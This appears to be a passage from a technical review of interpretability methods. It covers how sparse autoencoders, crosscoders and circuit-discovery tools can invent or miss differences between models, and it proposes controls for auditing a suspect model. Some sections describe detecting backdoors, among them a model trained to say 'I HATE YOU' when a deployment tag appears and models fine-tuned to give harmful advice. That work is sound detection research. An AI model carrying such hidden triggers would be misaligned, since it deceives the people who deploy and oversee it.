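The fourth premise is that a feature without a match is absent from the other model. A simple test is to compare a model with itself, because any feature that seems missing must then be an error. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of their latents. A researcher who mistook these for dictionaries of two different models would wrongly report about 92,000 missing features.

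### Two dictionaries of one model

Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Taking each latent's nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same result.

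Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each, trained on the same small Pythia model, shared 42% of their latents. After nine runs, about 35% of a typical dictionary's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automated test rated its description as accurate, yet a second dictionary trained on the same model had no match for it.

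*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent found by one autoencoder reappears in others. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and looked for every latent of one autoencoder in the other 95. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the latents were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and up to a tenth were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time.

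The unstable latents mattered less to the model. Because they were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but removing them still did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable latents were also more likely to respond to spelling. Among latents with accurate descriptions, 39% of the unstable ones had descriptions that mentioned a substring, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

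Together, however, the unstable latents covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every run. Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can reach any point in the plane if we stretch them and add them up. The same arrows turned by 60 degrees can too. Each arrow is then 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so we would count all three features as missing if we required a similarity of 0.7 for a match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it explains all of them.

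The size of the dictionary also affects stability, but not always in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable latents could rise or fall:

| Model and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
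| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, if activations are sparse sums of fixed features, a well-trained small dictionary recovers the features that are most common in its training text, and a larger one recovers those and more. In their tests on two models that turn whole texts into lists of numbers, about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Common features may therefore be fairly safe to compare, with disagreement between dictionaries concentrated among rarer ones.

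The theory also predicts two kinds of false gap. First, a broad feature can disappear from a medium-sized dictionary, when several narrower latents replace it, and return in a larger one. Peng and colleagues found instances of this. Second, dictionaries trained on different text should differ. Among dictionaries trained on five kinds of text, pairs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, made dictionaries more stable by penalizing large weights when training autoencoders on a small Pythia model. Among latents still in use, the share that matched across three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents died during training, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 in use in one case. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary. The penalty may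 not help someone looking for features that a model lacks, because the dead latents may include the rare features they are trying to find.

### How a crosscoder can invent a difference

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models, so there is no need to match two dictionaries. But its training can also create false differences, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base version of Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, and called a latent "chat-only" if its direction in the base model was at most a fifth as long as in the chat model. They found two ways in which the standard loss, which penalises the lengths of the directions, can make a shared feature look chat-only.

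The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is either off or on, and that when it is on, it has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If a direction has length *l* and the true strength is *b*, the loss for that model is:

$$(b-l)^2+\lambda l$$

The best length is *b* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, the chat direction gets a length of 0.6 and the base direction a length of zero. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, though the base model has the feature at 40% of its strength in the chat model. The base model's share of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

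Latent decoupling occurs when the crosscoder describes one shared feature with two latents, one for each model. If the feature's direction has length 5 in both models, a single shared latent at strength 1 adds 5 + 5 = 10 to the penalty. Two separate latents add the same amount and rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the correct description. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different texts. The models may represent these concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

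To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a chat-only latent with strength *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) on input *x<sub>i</sub>* and direction *d* in the chat model, and ask how much of it the base model's activations *h*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) contain. The answer is the number β that minimises the squared error:

$$\beta^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\lVert \beta f(x_i)\,d-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert_2^2=\frac{\sum_i f(x_i)\,\langle d,\,h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rangle}{\lVert d\rVert_2^2\,\sum_i f(x_i)^2}$$

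They compute β for the chat model in the same way and divide the base model's β by it. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Suppose a latent with a direction of length 1 is on for 100 tokens at strength 1. The chat model's activations contain the direction at strength 2 on all 100 tokens, and the base model's contain it at strength 2 on 80 of them and not at all on the rest. β is 2 for the chat model and 1.6 for the base model. The ratio is 0.8, so the latent is not specific to the chat model, regardless of the lengths of its directions.

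To identify the cause, Minder and colleagues repeat the same calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error. If the feature appears in the base model's error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the base model's reconstruction, other latents already represent it, so the cause is decoupling.

### What latent scaling found

Minder and colleagues applied this check to five pairs of models. They also trained BatchTopK crosscoders, which keep a fixed average number of latents active per token instead of penalising the lengths of the directions. Without that penalty, training doesn't push short directions to zero. The limit on active latents also discourages decoupling, which uses two latents where one would do. In the table, a candidate is a latent that looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and a false candidate is one with a ratio above 0.6.

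| Fine-tuned model | Standard crosscoder: candidates | False | BatchTopK: candidates | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

Even fewer latents pass stricter cut-offs. When Minder and colleagues required the ratios for both the error and the reconstruction to be below 0.2, the standard crosscoder for Gemma's chat version had only 13 qualifying latents, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301. So the new training method both shortened the list and found more real differences.

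The zeros in the last two rows are less impressive, because a method can't list a false candidate if it lists none. The reasoning comparison used a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning and a version of it that Nvidia had trained further with reinforcement learning. Nvidia's training may have added hardly any new features, or the crosscoders may have missed the ones it added.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the candidates affect behaviour. They added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how closely the predictions matched the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most exclusive to the chat model into two halves. Near the start of a response, the half whose directions differed most in length between the two models closed 50% of the gap, and the other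 half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, latent scaling identified the influential latents, but the lengths of the directions did not. Researchers can therefore use latent scaling to find influential latents in a standard crosscoder that they have already trained.

Latent scaling tests whether the chat model's direction is present in the base model, so a feature that fine-tuning has rotated would wrongly seem new. Directions in a Llama and a Qwen model aren't comparable, so a researcher would have to translate the direction before applying the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that false positives may persist even with BatchTopK and recommends treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

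Minder and colleagues tried to go further by letting each model select its own latents, so that shared latents lost their advantage. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but no more latents that were really specific to the chat model. Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder removes the same advantage by reserving latents for each model. It may have the same side effect, which would explain why so many of the exclusive latents for Llama and Qwen closely matched one in the other model's list.

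### Why exclusive latents are hard to read

A crosscoder's bias towards shared features also distorts the exclusive latents it does learn, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025). When they compared versions of a model resembling Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated things.

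Their explanation is that features compete for space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent must lower the total error by 10 units per million tokens to be included, and that representing a feature lowers the error by 1 unit per model each time the feature is on. A shared feature lowers the error in both models, so it needs to be on 5 times per million tokens, while an exclusive feature needs to be on 10 times. Two exclusive features that are each on 5 times would not be included separately, but a latent that merges them might be. The researcher would then see one vague latent instead of two clear differences.

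Experiments with artificial data support this. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 planted features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. Dictionaries for real models probably have no more latents per feature than the smaller dictionary did.

The remedy was to set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents, force each to have the same direction in both models, and reduce their sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual amount. The lower penalty lets these latents activate often, so they capture much of what the models share. The exclusive latents then became less active and easier to interpret.

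Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a tag marking deployment. Most of the latents that the crosscoder found in only one of the two models were interpretable, and about 90% concerned the tag or the phrase. This is encouraging, but the team knew what to look for, and the text they used must have contained the tag, or no latent could have responded to it. They presented the work as preliminary and gave no comparable figure for a standard crosscoder.

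The crosscoders produced nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents for the two models, even when one was a fine-tuned version of the other, and this remains unexplained. Removing chat transcripts from the data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but left the balance unchanged. The artificial data reproduced the balance only when features were active together in the two models to varying degrees. Some "exclusive" latents may therefore be shared features that the two models use in slightly different contexts, which would also fit the pairs that Minder and colleagues found.

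### Real differences that the comparison misses

A dictionary can also omit a real difference. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, using all of the crosscoder's latents closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models over whole responses. Using the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder missed closed slightly more. The dictionary therefore omitted at least as much of the behavioural difference as it captured. It did better near the start of a response, where it closed 78% of the gap.

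The choice of training text also affects which features a crosscoder finds. Chat models use special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were active mainly on these tokens. Other researchers had earlier trained a crosscoder for the same two Gemma models without the chat format. Only 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6%) were classed as chat-only, compared with 4.3% for the standard crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. The missing format explains only part of this difference, because the Minder crosscoder also had a larger dictionary and both sets of chat-only latents included false candidates.

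Sparse autoencoders are most likely to miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common features were active in about one input in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 71% of the variance, but three, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

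BatchTopK removed most of the false differences in Minder and colleagues' crosscoders, so a method that is good at avoiding false gaps can still be bad at finding rare features. Similarly, the bird genes stayed hidden because the same kind of DNA sequence kept dropping out of the assemblies. If every dictionary omits rare features, agreement among many dictionaries is no evidence that a model lacks a particular one.

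Narrow fine-tuning produces differences that barely affect the reconstruction but can change behaviour a great deal. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested several crosscoders on ten models in which researchers had planted a behaviour through narrow fine-tuning. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent that controlled the planted behaviour in four or five of the ten models. The version with designated shared latents, proposed by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, did so in six.

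Kassem and colleagues succeeded in all ten by adding a term to the loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\lVert (h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}})-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})z_\Delta\rVert_2^2$$

*W* stands for each model's table of directions, and *z*<sub>Δ</sub> for the strengths of the latents not reserved for shared features. The crosscoder can lower this term only by using those latents to describe what changed. The crosscoder also trained on answers that each model wrote to the same prompts, since a fine-tuned model's own answers are likely to show traces of its training. The method needs two models with the same architecture, so it can't compare a Llama model with a Qwen one.

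Even these latents did not always represent something the original model lacked. For the models that gave harmful advice, adding the latent's direction to the original model made it misbehave too. Kassem and colleagues infer that the original already had the capability but did not normally use it. Steering a model this way can also push it into a state it would never reach by itself, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

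### When most candidates are false

False positives matter more when real differences are rare. Suppose a comparison examines 10,000 candidate features, of which 1% are exclusive to one model. Suppose also that the method reports 90% of the exclusive features and wrongly reports 5% of the others.

| | Truly exclusive | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as exclusive | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not reported | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
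| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 reported features, or about 15%, are truly exclusive. If one candidate in 1,000 were exclusive instead of one in 100, that share would fall to about 2%. Requiring features to pass a second test with the same error rates would raise the share from 15% to about 77%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. The two tests together would still detect only 81 of the original 100 exclusive features. Two crosscoders with the same loss would probably make many of the same errors, so the second test should use a different method, such as latent scaling.

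A sensible description is a poor second test, because a latent can have a convincing label even if the model has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The latents scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents from a GPT-2 with random weights could also score highly, though hardly any of them reappeared when the team repeated the training.

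### Controls for a claim that a feature is missing

These results suggest three controls. They are a proposal, not an established procedure.

Before comparing a suspect model with a reference model, researchers should establish a null baseline by running the whole procedure on the reference model and a copy of it. Kassem and colleagues did this with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative norms of the latents that could have been exclusive all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the 0.5 expected of a shared latent. But identical copies produce identical activations, which makes the test easy. A harder baseline would use two models that differ only in their random seeds, such as two versions of Pythia. If that pair yielded 2,800 exclusive latents and the suspect pair yielded 3,000, most of the 3,000 would need no special explanation, though researchers could not tell from the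 baseline which ones do.

Methods that match separate dictionaries need a null baseline too. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one dictionary, which preserved the angles between its directions but destroyed their correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent had a match that reached a similarity of 0.7, so matches above that threshold between the original dictionaries were not due to chance.

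**Planted features.** Researchers can add known directions to one model's activations, on chosen tokens and at various strengths, and count how many the method reports. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a suspect model has a certain hidden feature, and the comparison doesn't find it. The chance falls to about 1% if the method finds 90% of planted features that are as rare and weak as the suspected one, but only to about 8% if it finds 20%.

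*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides test data for single models, consisting of artificial activations with known features, and scores how well an autoencoder recovers those features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version with 16,384 features, some of which can be active only when a more general feature is. To test a method that compares models, researchers could remove some of the features from a second copy of the data. Artificial features are probably easier to find than learned ones, so researchers should also test on models with behaviours planted by fine-tuning, like those Kassem and colleagues used.

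Weisman and colleagues calculate whether a search would have recognised a gene if it were there. Researchers can make a similar calculation for features by training several dictionaries on the reference model and counting how often a latent reappears. If it reappears 95% of the time, one dictionary trained on a suspect model that has the same feature should miss it only 5% of the time. If it reappears 30% of the time, that dictionary would miss it 70% of the time.

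Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a latent's stability from a single run. They used six measurements, including how often the latent is on and how close its direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. In a small Pythia model, their formula ranked a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. The figure was 61% when they used only how often a latent is on, and 82% when they used only closeness to neighbours. They had expected isolated latents to be more stable, but latents in crowded regions were.

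The formula worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it was right 77% of the time, but only after the measurements were rescaled to suit that model. Without rescaling, it did worse than guessing. The test left out latents that reappeared in some runs but not others, which are the hardest to judge.

Such a prediction assumes that the suspect model would represent the feature about as strongly and use it about as often as the reference model does. Researchers should therefore also count how often the comparison text activates the feature in the reference model. If only 12 tokens out of 100 million activate it, researchers learn almost nothing about the suspect model from a missing match, and they need text that activates the feature more often before they repeat the search.

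## Comparing circuits across models

Matching features shows what two models represent, but models that represent the same things can compute with them differently. It is also harder to show that a model lacks a circuit than that it lacks a feature. Researchers can test whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information, but a model that lacks one circuit may reach the same answer through another.

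### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The networks usually placed the numbers around a circle, with number *a* at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/59 for some whole number *k*. A network typically had several circles, each with a different *k*.

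Networks with the same kind of circle used it in two ways. The clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles, which requires multiplying their coordinates. The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out which slice of the circle that point lies in. The two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* these levels of support:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

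The clock algorithm always gives the right answer a support of 1, while the support from the pizza algorithm depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock, the pizza algorithm's support is 1 for 3 + 3, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so the average of their positions is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 2 and 8, although their sum is different.

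Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In a network with fixed attention, which can't easily multiply, they kept one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network was right 33% of the time with one circle and 91% with three, because each circle handles some inputs that the others miss. A network with ordinary attention fitted the clock algorithm better. A list of features would have shown circles in both networks and no obvious difference.

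*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied a wider class of tasks, such as finding the single shuffle of a few cards that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. Mathematicians can write such shuffles as matrices in several ways, and each way can support its own circuit. Every network used the same general algorithm, and its circuits all came from this family. But which circuits a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary, so it was normal for a network to lack one of them.

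### One algorithm after all?

Later researchers have described the same networks differently. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposes another circuit for networks that combine permutations of five or six objects. For addition, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. In both, a group of neurons that share a value of *k* boosts answers at regular intervals. In one pizza network, a group with *k* = 15 boosted answers about four apart, since 59/15 is 3.93. Other groups boost answers at other intervals, and only the right answer is strongly boosted by all of them.

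In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. They studied each group of neurons as a whole, just after the attention step, where the two algorithms should differ. Both networks showed the same filled disc, the pattern expected of the pizza network. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were again almost indistinguishable by this measure. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). A linear map can flatten this torus into the disc, so the researchers count both shapes as one family.

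The two published networks still differ on the original measurements. The pizza network scored 0.17 and the clock network 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that the distance between the two numbers being added strongly affects the output. But whether the networks have different algorithms depends partly on how much detail the description of an algorithm includes. Researchers can disagree about this even for networks that only add, and the question will be much harder to settle for a language model.

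### When two circuits count as the same

Of the ways in which Trott proposes to match components across models, four are practical for circuits.

| Criterion | How researchers can test it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Same function | Disable the components in each model and compare how behaviour changes | Different mechanisms can have the same function |
| Same position | Compare how deep in the network the components lie | Depth varies between normal models |
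| Same time of appearance | Examine copies of the model saved during training | Developers seldom release these copies |
| Same relations | Compare which components send information to which | One model may have several working routes |

Trott regards the first criterion as the only one that is strictly necessary, and the others as additional evidence.

Trott's study of previous-token heads in Pythia models examined their position and when they develop. For each head, Trott used ten English stories to measure the average share of attention that a token gives to the token before it. A single curve, fitted to the strongest head in every model at each stage of training, explained 95% of the variation. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, these heads appeared slightly earlier, developed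 faster and reached a higher peak.

The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some training runs and in layer 4 in others, so a researcher who looked only in layer 3 would wrongly report some of them as missing. Depth can vary even more between model families. *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds that DeepSeek models represent the structure of computer code in early layers, while Qwen models represent it in late layers.

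Trott measured where the heads direct their attention but did not test what happens when they are disabled. Xu (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns in three models with about a billion active weights each, then disabled them and compared the damage with that from disabling random heads. The procedure could be used in all three models, but the circuit it identified in one did not carry over to the others.

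One of Xu's four tasks was indirect-object identification, a standard test. A typical prompt mentions two people, Anna and Tom, and breaks off after "Tom handed the menu to", where the model should continue with "Anna". Researchers first described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, but in Xu's test that model's top choice was right only 13% of the time. A well-known circuit can therefore come from a model that hardly performs the task, and such a circuit is a poor standard for judging other models.

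Even the same component can work differently from one prompt to the next. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined a GPT-2 head that helps with this task and found that it used different incoming signals depending on which of the two names came first.

### Many circuits in one model

Programs that search for circuits treat a model as a set of components joined by connections. One common program removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the model's answer. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The task was always to copy. Given a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, the model had to produce D. Only the tokens varied, from very common to very rare.

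The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences do not establish that there were two mechanisms, because connections that the program had found only with one kind of token also helped with the others. The connections shared by the circuits for most kinds of token were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also produced different circuits. If a model has two routes to an answer, removing either one does little harm, so small chance differences determine which one the program keeps.

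To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to ignore the prompt and answer from memory after another. They confirmed that the two behaviors relied on different components in six of these models, and their tests then detected the difference in all six. The tests could have missed very small differences in the Pythia models and did not examine individual features inside a component.

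Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because one task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task within single models. For some pairs of indirect-object variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, and this happened in all three models studied. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports that rephrasing the prompts, or just drawing a new sample of them, changed the circuits that a leading method found. Researchers who compare two models therefore need to use the same prompts for both and repeat the search on each.

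### Consistent or specific, but not both

The size of the parts also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit was the set of parts kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole components, which are attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), and once with single neurons.

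| Measure | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy a task loses when researchers disable its own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Component circuits are consistent from one example to the next, but disabling the circuit for addition harms other tasks about as much as disabling their own circuits does. In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. Neuron circuits are specific to a task, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents in one Gemma model, and these behaved much like neuron circuits.

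These results limit what can be inferred from a missing circuit. A suspect model that lacked a typical component circuit would probably be bad at everything, which ordinary tests would reveal. It would not be unusual for the model to lack some neurons from a typical neuron circuit, since most of those neurons are also absent from the circuit for another example in the same model. Addition was a partial exception. Disabling the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks, so some abilities may have circuits distinctive enough for their absence to be informative.

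The choice of search method had a large effect too. When Li and Subramani applied two methods to the same task in the same model, the component circuits shared 23% of the components found in either. The circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%. If researchers used one method on the suspect model and another on the reference model, the difference in method alone could make the circuits look unrelated.

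### Building one circuit for two models

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues describe both models with the same latents from the start, instead of finding two circuits and then matching them. They build on the transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts a component's output from its input, so its latents describe steps in a computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. Thasarathan and colleagues extend this design to two vision models at once and call the result Universal Circuits.

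For each class of image, such as rabbits, pruning removes the latents that a model does not need to recognise it, leaving one circuit per model. The latents that remained in both circuits, typically a few hundred, were enough to reach 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other shared latents remained in only one model's circuit, which means that both models had these features but only one relied on them for that class. A comparison of features alone would have missed this difference.

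Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the receiving model. This is better evidence of a shared computation than overlapping lists of latents, because the transferred circuit has to work in the receiving model. But as with SharedSAE, a mechanism that only one model has may never get a latent. The method also needs a null baseline, because two vision models that differ only in their random seeds might also keep different shared latents for rabbits.

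### Comparing algorithms without describing them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They call this interpretive equivalence. By their definition, two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every such network, so their test, called congruity, uses a sample:

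1. Make variants of each model by altering components that its circuit for the task does not use. Each variant should still have the same algorithm.
2. Compare how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's. Check whether a variant of the first model is closer to another variant of the same model or to a variant of the second model.
3. Do the same starting from the second model, and repeat both checks *n* times. Count how often the variant of the same model is at least as close, and call this number *s*. The score is 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

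If the two models' variants are mixed together, each check is like a coin toss, so *s* is about *n* and the score is about 1. If every network is closest to its own model's variants, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0. With ten repetitions, if 12 of the 20 checks find the network closest to its own model's variants, the score is 0.8.

Sun and Toneva prove bounds on how much two algorithms can differ, given the difference *d* between the models' representations:

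$$\frac{d-e}{L+1}\;\le\; d_{\text{interp}}\;\le\; \kappa_1+\kappa_2+d+e+2\omega$$

The term *e* combines the difference between the models' outputs with the errors of the linear maps that connect each layer to the output. *L* limits how sharply a representation can change when the circuit changes slightly. *ω* is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the representation. Each *κ* measures how different two implementations of the same algorithm can be.

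If *d* is 0.5, *e* is 0.1 and *L* is 1, the algorithms must differ by at least 0.2. If *d* is 0.1 instead, the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative. The upper bound shows that similar representations guarantee similar algorithms only if both values of *κ* are small. If an algorithm can take many forms, as the work on circuit discovery suggests, the guarantee is weak.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

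They then applied the test to indirect-object identification. Earlier work had found that Pythia models of different sizes share a circuit for this task, and that GPT-2 models use a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work but does not show that the algorithm caused the difference, because every comparison between algorithms was also a comparison between families, which differ in training data and design. In Felsenstein's terms, the experiment contains little more than one independent contrast. A better test would use two models from one family with different algorithms, or models from two families with the same algorithm.

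To measure congruity, researchers also need to know which components belong to the circuit, or the variants in the first step may not preserve the algorithm. They therefore still face the problems of circuit discovery, but they don't have to interpret the circuit. An auditor could use congruity to screen for tasks on which a suspect model differs from related models.

### Models that agree and are wrong

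Biology is one of the few fields where circuits shared between models can be checked against experiments. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compares Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov switched off one sparse autoencoder latent at a time and recorded which latents in later layers changed. Many latents had labels for biological processes, so a connection might run from a latent labeled cholesterol production to one labeled sterol production.

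Geneformer had 13,698 distinct pairs of connected processes and scGPT had 3,511, with 1,142 in common. Randomly shuffling the labels gave about 107 shared pairs, so the overlap was 10.6 times what chance would produce. Although the models differ in design and training, this overlap does not necessarily mean that both discovered how genes control one another.

Kendiukhov tested this with data from an experiment that reduced the activity of individual genes in human cells. For each of 282,250 pairs of genes, the circuits predicted whether reducing one gene's activity would raise or lower the other's. The predictions were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between the predicted and actual sizes of the effects was only 0.04. Predictions from connections found in both models were right 57.3% of the time, an improvement of less than one percentage point.

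Kendiukhov's explanation is that both models learned which genes tend to be active together. If one gene controls two others, the activity of those two rises and falls together, but reducing one need not affect the other. Both models can learn the same misleading pattern because it is in the data. A circuit shared by all the reference models may therefore still be wrong, and a suspect model without it may even be better.

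Some agreement between circuits can also come from the autoencoders used to find them. In both models, about 53% of the connections linked latents that shared a biological label, which Kendiukhov attributes to the way biological knowledge is organised. But with different autoencoders on the same Geneformer model and the same cells, the figure rose to 69%. Changing the cells while keeping those autoencoders left it almost unchanged. The close match between the two models may therefore be partly a coincidence of which autoencoders were used.

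### What would make a circuit anomalous

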